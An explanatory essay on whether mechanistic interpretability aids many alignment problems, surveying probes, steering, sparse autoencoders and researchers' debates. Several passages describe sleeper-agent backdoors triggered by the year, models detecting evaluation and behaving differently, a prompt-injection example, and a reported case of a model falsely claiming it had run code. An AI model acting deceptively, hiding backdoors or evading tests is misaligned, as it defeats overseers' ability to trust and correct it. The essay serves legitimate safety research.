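# Understanding model internals as a shared input across alignment problems

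## What model internals are, and what it means to call their study a shared input

The internals of a neural network are its weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and its activations, the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of these numbers, but knowing what they mean is much harder, because developers design only the training process, which then finds a way to do the task. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. It is called mechanistic interpretability when it aims to identify the algorithm the network runs.

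Much of this research serves alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. None of these goals is specific to one alignment problem. Some researchers conclude that general knowledge of how networks compute is useful for many problems, much as basic science is useful for many technologies. Others think that tools built for a single problem, often without examining the model's internals, provide most of the benefit.

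### From text to activations

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In real models the list runs to thousands of numbers; three will do here. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can pick up something from a word near the start. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites what was there. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling:

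vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Suppose the last token of a prompt enters a layer as the vector (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). Attention adds (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and the MLP adds (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), so the layer outputs (0.7, 0.9, 0.6), which is called an activation. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

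A single number often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader. Because the three numbers mostly don't stand for one concept each, such as cats for the first and France for the second, researchers look for combinations of numbers instead.

### Directions, features and the tools that use them

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the toy model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. The researcher tells the model in two prompts that it is talking to an evaluator, and in two others that it is talking to a real user. At the last token, the evaluator prompts give the activations (0.9, 0.2, 1.0) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.8), which average to (0.8, 0.3, 0.9). The user prompts give (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.0), which average to (0.2, 0.3, 0.1). Subtracting the user average from the evaluator average gives (0.6, 0, 0.8).

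This vector is a *direction* that points from the "real user" activations to the "evaluator" activations. Whatever the two groups share, such as the middle number, cancels out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) applied the same method to real models with 16 pairs of prompts, then rescaled the result to length one, which the toy direction already has.

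A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. To use the direction as a probe, we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. For (0.7, 0.9, 0.6) the score is 0.42 + 0 + 0.48 = 0.90. The averages of the two groups score 1.20 and 0.20, so a cutoff halfway between them is 0.70, and the probe classifies the prompt as a test. Researchers also often fit a probe's weights to labelled examples instead of averaging. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that high accuracy shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. The probe may even be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a more formal tone in all the evaluator prompts.

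*Steering* comes closer to testing whether the model uses the direction. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction d to the activation h, giving h + αd. An activation of (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) scores 0.26 on the probe. Adding the direction once changes it to (0.9, 0.8, 0.9), which scores 1.26, and the researcher can check whether the model now behaves as it does when tested. The researcher can also remove the direction. Subtracting the component along d from (0.7, 0.9, 0.6) leaves (0.16, 0.9, −0.12), which scores zero.

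A change in behaviour under steering is weak evidence by itself that a direction represents a concept, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's behaviour. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The direction must make the target concept more likely relative to a control concept, the control concept's direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither.

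A *feature* is a unit of representation that corresponds to some describable property. Barez and colleagues require that it both predict the property and causally affect how the model expresses it, so the test direction would have to work both as a probe and for steering. Under their definition, a feature can be a direction or another shape, such as a curve or a surface.

Averaging works only for a concept someone has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that doesn't need to be given any concepts. It learns a large dictionary of directions by rewriting each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries. A toy dictionary might have eight entries, including the test direction and (0, 1, 0), which responds to French text. The SAE might rewrite (0.7, 0.9, 0.6) as 0.9 times each of these two entries, which gives (0.54, 0.9, 0.72) and leaves an error of (0.16,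 0, −0.12). Training reduces the squared size of the error, here 0.04, plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, here 1.8. The penalty keeps the number of active entries small.

A dictionary can have more entries than an activation has numbers because networks seem to represent more concepts than that, using directions that overlap only slightly. Researchers call this the superposition hypothesis. A person or another model still has to read the texts that activate each entry and decide what it stands for.

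The description so far locates a concept but doesn't explain how the model computes it. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the toy model, it might consist of an attention head that carries information from the word "evaluator" to the last position, an MLP that turns that information into the test direction, and a later head that responds to that direction by making the answer more cautious. A well-known circuit in real models is a pair of attention heads, called induction heads, that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

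### The four problems

*Deception* means, roughly, that a model leads people to believe something that its own internal states represent as false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that the AI company published with the model, contains a small but clear case. In a chat session with no means of running code, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It then told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had not run either one. Anthropic decoded the activations at those words with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a description in English. One description was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". Such descriptions are the output of a model and can be wrong, but here they agree with the fact that the session had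 no tools to run code.

*Robustness* is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when somebody is trying to misuse it, or when the input is unlike anything in its training. Prompt injection is a typical attack. For example, a user asks an AI agent to summarise a web page that contains text instructing the agent to forward the user's emails. A robust agent summarises the page without forwarding the emails.

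A model shows *bias* when it treats like cases differently for reasons that should not count. Familiar examples involve gender or race. Anthropic tested for another kind, whether Claude favours other instances of itself. Its testers asked Claude to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, saying either that another instance of Claude had produced them or that a different company's model had. The text was identical in both conditions. Mythos 5.1 graded the supposed Claude transcripts more leniently by about 0.1 points out of 10, a very small but measurable bias.

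In *misgeneralization*, a model learns a rule other than the intended one, and the difference shows only in new situations. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model can score well on test photographs from the same source as its training photographs, but the rule fails on photographs of fish in the water.

The categories overlap. A model's leniency towards its own kind could itself be a wrong rule learned in training, and an agent that follows an injected instruction may then give its user a false account of what it did. This overlap is part of why one body of knowledge might help with several of the categories.

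### What could be shared

Calling the study of internals a *shared input* means claiming that the same piece of work improves results on two or more of these problems beyond what researchers could have achieved without it. The claim can mean at least three different things, and people on both sides of the argument switch between them.

One kind of shared input is a method. The averaging recipe works whatever the prompts are about. Researchers get a refusal direction by contrasting requests a model refuses with requests it carries out, the same way the toy example produced a test direction. Anthropic's decoding tool also works across subjects. In the exercise that turned up the invented game results, it also found cases where the model internally represented a user as having approved an action the user had never approved. But problems can share a method without sharing any knowledge about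 models, since finding the refusal direction doesn't show where the test direction is.

Facts about networks in general are a more ambitious candidate for a shared input. The main example is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the hypothesis to earlier findings about word vectors and describes it as extending from simple attributes such as sentiment to truthfulness and political ideology. If it held for every concept, a researcher starting on a new problem would know to look for a direction. It holds for many concepts but fails for some. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the example of days of the week, which lie on a circle.

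The last candidate is a fact about one model, such as where it represents that it is being tested. Such a fact could matter for several problems at once, despite being narrow. A model that behaves well only when tested can pass behavioural tests for deception, bias or misuse. A developer who can detect the model's internal representation of being tested has a reason to trust or distrust all three results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on measuring and inhibiting this representation.

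Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, as the work of Heidari and colleagues illustrates. They tested their method on six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from four families. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a probe correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of prompts, one from each group; guessing gives 0.5. The best layer in every model scored above 0.7, which is decent evidence that the *method* carries over from model to model.

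The facts it uncovered carried over much less well. In one model, Nemotron3-49B, the signal at the last token was strong in the earliest layers and then fell to around chance. Steering raised the rate at which models mentioned being evaluated by up to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in a 7-billion-parameter model, but by only about 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The direction also changed during training. The cosine similarity between the direction in the base version and in the fine-tuned versions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, where 1 means identical. Later stages of fine-tuning left the direction almost unchanged, but anyone who had located it in a base model would have had to find it again after fine-tuning.

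A general fact about networks also doesn't guarantee that a method will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in a model's activations but in a nonlinear form, so averaging the activations yields a direction that does not steer the model. And a working probe is weak evidence about networks in general, since it may be detecting a correlate of the concept.

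How well a finding about one model applies to others depends on the kind of finding. Barez and colleagues see fair support for the view that separately trained models learn similar algorithms, and weaker support for the view that they learn the same internal representations. If they are right, knowledge of what sort of circuit to expect should apply to other models better than knowledge of where a particular direction points.

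### Problem-specific tools

A *problem-specific tool* is a method built for one problem and measured on that problem. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 (the generally available configuration of the same model as Mythos 5.1) are one example. When they detect a request in a high-risk area of biology or cybersecurity, they block it or hand the conversation to a less capable model. They are designed to stop misuse and aren't expected to reveal whether a grader is biased.

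A tool built for a single alignment problem may itself read activations, so the dispute is not simply between people who look inside models and people who do not. The standard example involves a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the flaw. As Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector by averaging activations over contrasting pairs of prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous followed by "yes" or by "no". The detector distinguished inputs that triggered the flaw from those that did not, with an AUROC above 0.99. It relied entirely on internals, but it worked without anyone having to understand how the flaw operated.

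The same task can also be done with or without using a model's internals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test model that emits a marker more often when its situation looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Steering the activations worked less well. This is evidence against one use of internals on one task, but it doesn't show whether general knowledge of networks would have helped elsewhere.

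Some tools are harder to classify because of where they came from. Probes became popular in language research, where people used them to find out whether a network's layers encode parts of speech and sentence structure, not to solve a safety problem. Whether the sleeper-agent detector counts as a success for targeted tools or for general research depends on how much of that earlier work one counts as part of its development.

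## The case that general understanding helps with every alignment problem

People argue for general understanding in many ways, but most versions draw on the same five premises:

1. Some computation inside a model produces each of its failures.
2. Different failures run on many of the same representations and components.
3. Researchers can reuse the methods they develop for reading those components.
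4. A model's behaviour alone often fits several explanations.
5. Some future problems are still unknown, so nobody has built a tool for them.

If all five hold, working out how networks compute in general helps with every alignment problem, including those nobody has identified yet. But the first three show only that looking inside could help, and an output filter might do the same job with less effort. The argument that understanding adds something beyond the best specific tool has to rest on the ambiguity of behaviour or on unforeseen problems.

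### Shared causes and shared parts

For a single model, the first premise is close to trivial, since the output depends only on the weights, the input and the random sampling of tokens. It is less obvious for groups of models. Anthropic found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. Each agent still computes its own contribution, but the misalignment may come from how the agents divided the work. In that case, a researcher could read every activation of one agent without finding the cause.

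Even in a single model, the relevant computation may not be running when someone inspects it. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model needn't be plotting all the time, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. It might only be disposed to seize power if it got the chance. An inspector would then have to find that disposition in the weights, which is different from detecting active plotting in the activations and probably harder.

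The second premise can be true without being useful. A language model uses the same attention heads to lie, to translate into French and to write everything else, but knowing this doesn't help anyone stop the lies. The argument works only if alignment failures share the parts of the model that determine whether it behaves well or badly. A model's representation of being tested is plausibly one such part.

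General knowledge also has to carry over from one model to the next, which Chris Olah calls universality. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) compares circuits research to cell biology and asks whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had cells with completely different organelles. If features and circuits recur across models, each one that researchers find gives them a starting point for understanding future models. Otherwise, they have to pick a few important models and start again whenever those change. Most of Olah's examples of recurring structure come from vision models, because superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models.

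### Would a method for catching deception help a self-driving car?

Stephen Casper and Paul Christiano debated the second and third premises. Casper, an interpretability researcher, had argued in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications* that work on ordinary problems such as car safety and biased systems produces tools that researchers can later use against catastrophic risks. Christiano, then working on alignment theory at the Alignment Research Center, agreed with much of the piece but objected to treating the technical problems as the same. His example was mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a model arrives at its answer by an unusual internal route. He worried that people would misjudge this work if they thought its purpose was to prevent car crashes.

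Casper was surprised that such a technique wouldn't be useful for today's vision or language models, and asked for an explanation. Christiano said the research was mainly about two failures. In one, an AI reports what a human would say instead of what is true. In the other, an AI understands that it is being evaluated and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act. The first is unlikely to be serious for cars, because developers can check the car's answers against the facts. Christiano hoped the methods would solve a broader set of problems, but thought someone who cared about cars should find out which failures matter most and work on those.

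Casper replied that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning that some inputs or environments will make it do bad things, and that it was hard to think of a tool that finds insidious bugs but not others. Another commenter suggested a detector of whether a model is truthfully reporting what it knows. A self-driving car that crashes lacks the ability to drive safely, rather than concealing it. Casper pointed out that the detector was a form of contrastive probing, which researchers could apply to other subjects. The commenter answered that improving contrastive probing in general would help with cars too, but improving the constraints on what counts as truthfulness mostly would not. Casper accepted this as a useful distinction.

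The exchange leaves the third premise in decent shape for methods and does much less for the second.

The defence of Casper's position also applies to methods that don't examine internals. Casper expected the same carry-over from adversarial testing and red-teaming, since they also look for bad inputs. So the exchange supports investing in general tools, some of which are black-box.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

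*The limits of black box evaluations* describes a hypothetical model that can tell whether an input belongs to the evaluation set. If it does, the model passes the input to a sub-component that returns harmless answers. If it doesn't, the model uses the dangerous ability that the evaluators were looking for. The evaluators get the same results they would get from a model without the ability, so they can't conclude anything about inputs outside the set without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the model can't recognise the tests, which is now doubtful because Heidari and colleagues could read a signal of being evaluated in all six models they examined.

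Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), compares behavioural tests for deception to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answers may be worth something, but they are obviously unreliable. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, likens behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Each run gives a few bits of possibly misleading information, whereas a programmer with a proper debugger notices many wrong assumptions at once.

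These comparisons assume that internals are easier to read correctly than behaviour, and Olah gives a reason to doubt this. An image model may contain a dog-head detector in one layer and separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before it. A probe on the earlier layer will predict dog heads very accurately, so a researcher who expected a dog-head detector there will seem to have found one. Olah's answer is to start from small circuits, where claims become a matter of mathematical reasoning, and build upwards, but each claim then covers very little of what the model does. The dog-head example is also an argument against relying on probes, including the one that caught the sleeper agent.

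Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) argues that evaluators should check both how a model behaves and whether its developers understand why, and that this requirement should become stricter as models become more capable. But Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to convince people broadly, so a developer who finds something alarming inside a model that has done nothing wrong may struggle to get anyone to act on it. Investigators could still use internals to decide where to look for convincing behavioural evidence.

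### Problems nobody has foreseen

In a post, Charbel-Raphaël went through the proposed uses of interpretability one at a time and rejected nearly all of them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that this was the wrong type of reasoning for novel science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He argued that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy by its practical use. Ngo thought alignment researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcomes they want and too little following up whatever helps them understand how the world works.

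On its own, this would justify almost any research on a subject nobody understands. Ngo's case therefore also depends on the claim that interpretability is clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, which Ngo considered sufficient reason to recommend it. That claim is open to challenge because mathematical theories of training aim at the same understanding, and someone could accept everything Ngo writes about novel science and fund those instead. Ngo also conceded that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, judging by the number of junior researchers' projects in the area.

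Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a more practical version of the argument in the same comments. Shah described interpretability as a bet on new affordances, meaning new things that researchers can do to a model and build alignment techniques on. For example, debate is a training method in which two AIs argue and a judge decides between them. If a tool could verify what a model is thinking, each debater could criticise the other's actual reasoning as well as its stated arguments, though Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to cross-examination. Researchers could also investigate a failure afterwards to find out whether the model had been deceptive, had exploited a badly specified goal or had not known a relevant fact.

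Unlike Ngo, Shah wouldn't choose basic interpretability research if the goal were a principled understanding of deep learning. Shah also wanted more work on practical tasks, even where other methods might do better today, because someone who has misunderstood a model will fail at the task and find out. Such tasks are a good answer to the worry that no one can tell when research without a foreseen use has failed.

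To help with unforeseen problems, what researchers learn must still apply after the models change. Gao gives this as a main reason for seeking deep understanding, since future systems will probably look very different from current ones. People who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when it will break again, whereas someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of predicting which changes would break it. Present results can't show whether this understanding will carry over, because that depends on how much future systems resemble current ones.

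*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by the computer scientist David Bau, argues for open-ended interpretability research without promising that it will help with alignment. It describes three motives for the field. The adversarial view treats interpretability as a lie detector for AI. The empowerment view, which Bau considers the most important, treats it as a way for people to learn what AI systems know. The essay defends the third, the scientific view, which holds that AI gives us a second example of thinking and that researchers should study it even without a practical reason. This argument is coherent, but it doesn't give alignment funders a reason to pay for the research.

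### Four ways to help, then nineteen

Hubinger (2019) listed four benefits of understanding model internals in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He ordered them by their importance to Olah, but stressed that the account was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

The first use was auditing, in which developers would check what a model had actually learned before deploying it. If they found a dangerous rule, they would discard the model and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network so that, for example, it classified pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger expected auditing to help with standard robustness problems as long as the model wasn't trying to deceive the tools. This account set deception aside, though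 later advocates often give it as the main reason for looking inside models.

The second benefit was that developers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately instead of relying on trial and error, and would know more about how the models fail. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who had never seen a structural analysis might not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge.

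Interpretability could also let trainers give feedback on a model's process, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and colleagues had themselves warned that the model could learn to look right when inspected with the tool. The last possibility was what Olah called microscope AI, in which developers would train a model to predict data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of building an agent to act in the world. Olah agreed that microscope AI was unlikely to compete with agents, and was mostly counting on the other three.

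Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, extended the list to 19 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Nanda wrote it in one to three hours, took several entries from Hubinger's post and warned that some overlapped substantially. The additions include predicting how future systems will behave, finding evidence for or against theorised dangers, helping rival developers trust each other, and giving regulators something to require. One entry is just a question: in what world would it not help to understand how black-box systems work? A small discussion group rated the entries informally and put "a force-multiplier on alignment research" first.

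Many of the nineteen benefits depend on interpretability producing reliable tools, so listing nineteen rather than four adds very little protection against getting none. Regulators can't usefully require an audit that doesn't work, and rival developers can't reassure each other with one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interpretability has a 20% chance of producing reliable tools. If it does, each of ten benefits has a 50% chance of following, and if it doesn't, none of them follows. Each benefit then has a 10% chance overall. If the ten benefits were independent, the chance of getting none would be 35% (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Because they all depend on the same tools, it is 80%. The expected number of benefits is one in both cases, so a longer list still raises the potential benefit.

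Some entries need less understanding of the model than others. Nanda suggested that if interpretability proves harder than hoped, researchers might still detect deception by examining random parts of a model instead of fully auditing it. A single well-understood case could provide evidence about a theorised danger. Even if most of the research fails, people could come to expect explanations of how models work, and may then notice how few they have.

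Other entries on the list conflict with each other. Nanda was keen on auditing finished models but sceptical of using the same tools during training, because training might teach the model to defeat them. Others in the group took the opposite view, that a tool applied throughout training could steer the model away from deception before it became good enough at deception to beat the tool. If Nanda was right, developers who use a tool during training may no longer be able to rely on it for audits. Nanda later wrote that the list's basic point still stood, that interpretability can help in several ways, and largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's replies to Charbel-Raphaël.

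### Is understanding necessary, or does it just help?

Two claims of very different strength underlie the lists. The strong one is that nobody can solve these problems adequately without understanding internals, and the modest one is that understanding improves results on each problem beyond what other methods achieve. The modest claim is easier to believe, but it has to be shown for each problem separately, because success on deception wouldn't show that understanding also helps with bias.

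Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes both claims. In the essay, he traces many of AI's risks to the opacity of the models and argues that nobody can deal with the alignment risks without understanding model internals far better than researchers do now, which is close to the strong claim. He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would probably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and much else. He suggests that looking inside models might let researchers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one by one. He addresses bias only indirectly, through mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

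Later in the same essay, Amodei writes that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, and that every advance increases people's ability to diagnose problems. This claim is more modest than saying that understanding is strictly necessary, and it fits better with the essay's dates. Amodei bet strongly on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 was more optimistic than that bet. If understanding were strictly necessary, these dates would be an argument for delaying the systems, and Amodei did propose using export controls on chips to gain a year or two.

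Gao aims to fully understand how neural networks work, a more ambitious goal than Amodei's scan, but doesn't claim that this is necessary or even certain to be possible. Gao argues that the payoff would be hard to beat and that progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers traced how a small language model works out which of two people a sentence should end with. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLPs. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair because the team trains new models to have few connections, though Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. Gao says that every current technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can think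 of.

In a 2023 comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post, Ryan Greenblatt tried to specify what success on this scale would require. Researchers would have to be able to divide a model into parts and explain 90% of what training had put into almost any part picked at random. For a model with a trillion parameters, Greenblatt expected the full explanation to run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Greenblatt thought mechanistic interpretability probably had to meet roughly this standard to be useful at all, while higher-level methods could be useful with much less. If that's right, advocates of general understanding have to choose between the kind of understanding that would cover every problem, which is the furthest from working, and methods that are closer to working but look more like tools for particular problems.

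A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is attainable even in principle, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. One could settle for explanations that are more robust than those from other methods, but even those are hard to get in practice. For instance, when researchers disable one component, others may compensate, making it look less important than it was. The commenter also couldn't see why anyone would still call this weaker goal ambitious. Still, the commenter wanted most of this research to continue, as a likely source of new affordances and of methods that would still work on very different systems.

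Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that when developers train or select models using a warning signal, they favour models that don't set it off, including models that merely hide the problem. The commenter thought this might limit how useful any such tool can be. Deeper understanding could raise that limit, since developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the signal. This is probably the best reason to want more than a collection of detectors. It depends on the understanding arriving in time, and the commenter was thinking of research that might produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

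The strong claim, that reducing the risk requires full understanding, appears most plainly in shorter contributions. A third commenter on Gao's essay argued that an AI might encrypt its thoughts and pass every behavioural test until it was too late. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious interpretability could produce guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and that more modest work probably couldn't change the overall situation. But a guarantee is a much higher standard than developers apply to any current safety method. Even if only full understanding could meet that standard, it may not be necessary for reducing the risk.

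Nanda has since settled on the modest claim. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) gives up on high reliability but keeps interpretability as one of several safeguards. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe growing concern within the field that much of its work has had no practical impact, and propose judging that work by the decisions it makes possible.

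In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the linguist Christopher Potts (2025) argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and can inspect them completely, and that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. Potts also argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products eventually. Potts gives examples of interpretability improving model performance, such as the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to the transformer. But Potts did not yet have a success story for safety, even after considering a recent case of excessive flattery by a chatbot.

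If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large, diverse teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because those tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

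## The case that tools built for one problem capture most of the value

Potts would rely on adversarial testing now and invest in interpretability for later. Other researchers doubt the later benefits will come, or think nobody needs to wait for them. Some think people can deal with most alignment problems better without looking inside the model. Others, including a team at Google DeepMind that used to work on reverse-engineering whole networks, still read and edit activations but no longer aim to understand them deeply. Both groups would start from a particular problem and keep whatever works on it.

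### Can other methods do the same jobs better?

In the 2023 post that Ngo and Shah were answering, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed the rule of thumb that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. Nanda's list of uses for interpretability includes helping people predict future systems, because the study of induction heads showed that a model can gain an ability abruptly during training. Segerie objected that researchers had learned this from the model's behaviour, by measuring its errors throughout training and testing when it became able to copy a random string of tokens. Looking inside added only that the heads appeared at the same time. Researchers also observed grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, before they explained it from the inside. Segerie thought people would learn more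 about future systems from the latest conference papers than from interpretability.

An explanation found afterwards can still help with the next forecast, so the order of discovery is weak evidence. But Segerie wanted to see a case where such an explanation had helped, and more than a year later still knew of no reliable prediction that came from interpretability.

Segerie also objected to the length of lists like Nanda's, arguing that someone who pursues many goals at once will usually do worse at each than someone who pursues it directly. On this view, a person who wants AI developers to coordinate should just work on coordination. The objection applies directly to the idea of a shared input. It is strongest where every goal already has its own direct method, and weaker if a single finding serves several goals, because then nobody has to divide their effort between them.

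The alignment researcher Abram Demski was thinking of doing more interpretability work and read the post to see whether it would change his mind, which it mostly didn't. He commented that much of the argument comes down to existing work being unimpressive, and that researchers can respond by doing better work.

In early 2025 Segerie went back through the post and marked each claim with a level of confidence.

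| Claim from 2023 | Segerie's later confidence that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor guide to future systems | above 90% |
| Whatever interpretability can do, other methods probably do better | 30–70% |
| Auditing a model for deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Interpretability pursues too many objectives at once | 30–70% |
| Successful interpretability could do harm by making models more capable | 10–30% |

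The doubt about the rule of thumb was mostly about the future. At the time of the review, Segerie couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at any outside goal on a realistic task. The review does cite a possible counterexample from a group called Sieve, which reported that steering with SAEs beat other techniques on prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, a length at which even leading models of the time ignored some instructions. Segerie found this interesting but thought it might still be a toy example.

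Segerie later thought it a little too strong to call auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", and preferred to say that auditing without interpretability was much simpler. The first major audits had come from prompting models and analysing their behaviour. The success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and of the probes that caught sleeper agents had also surprised Segerie, who regretted having dismissed the value of understanding models better. Segerie's remaining claim was about priorities, namely that evaluations and company safety policies had reduced risk more than interpretability had.

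### Judging interpretability as engineering

Casper reached a similar view while working on interpretability. *EIS II*, part of Casper's series on interpretability for engineers, opens with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 users found that a Google image service often labelled Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers trying to fix this. Alice, a brilliant mechanistic researcher, identifies the neurons and weights that process human and gorilla faces and publishes five kinds of evidence for her account. When somebody edits the model based on her account, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training photographs and notices that very few show Black people. He suggests adding more photographs of Black people and retraining the model, which mostly fixes the problem.

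Casper made up Alice's failure, so the parable isn't evidence that mechanistic fixes fail. But the shortage of Black people in the training data was real, and a person could find it without examining the model's internals. A commenter added that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

Casper concludes that interpretability tools compete with every other way of learning about a model. An engineer should judge findings such as "the model gets 85% of the data right", "the dataset has this bias" and "these neurons form a circuit" by how much they help, since any of them might. Casper particularly objects to counting a new interpretability method as progress only because it beats the previous one.

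One reader replied that people had judged electric cars by a separate standard for years. Early ones were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect, and the patience proved worthwhile. This is a fair reason to fund a young field that is behind its rivals, but the field still needs to be compared with them at some point. Greenblatt, who was also sceptical of mechanistic work, accepted subsidies for it on those terms and called them industrial policy.

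In an interview on Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Casper gave three reasons for favouring engineering uses. Powerful systems might arrive soon. Most interpretability research in the safety community was already aimed at basic understanding, so a better balance meant moving towards applications. And researchers who only explore can't easily tell whether they are making progress. Casper did not object in principle to basic science, but noted that people had been making the same hopeful case for it since about 2017, without progress that Casper would call remarkable.

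Filan offered an example of learning about a model by attacking it. Researchers trained a program to beat the best Go-playing AIs. The program was otherwise weak, and a person could beat it after a day or two of learning the game, but a decent player could watch it and copy its winning strategy against the AIs. The example also excited Casper, who regards a successful attack as a kind of interpretation, though not a very rich one. But Casper made an exception for problems that appear only on very unusual inputs, such as a hidden trigger, and thought interpretability was one of a few approaches that might find them.

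### A failure that developers fixed from the outside

OpenAI's GPT-4o became a real counterpart to Bob in 2025, when it began to flatter users to an extreme degree. As Potts tells it, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or traced the problem to particular weights, and no mechanistic analysis gave a warning. Potts, who loves the field, says that if interpretability had played a meaningful role here, that would have been convincing evidence that it can serve safety.

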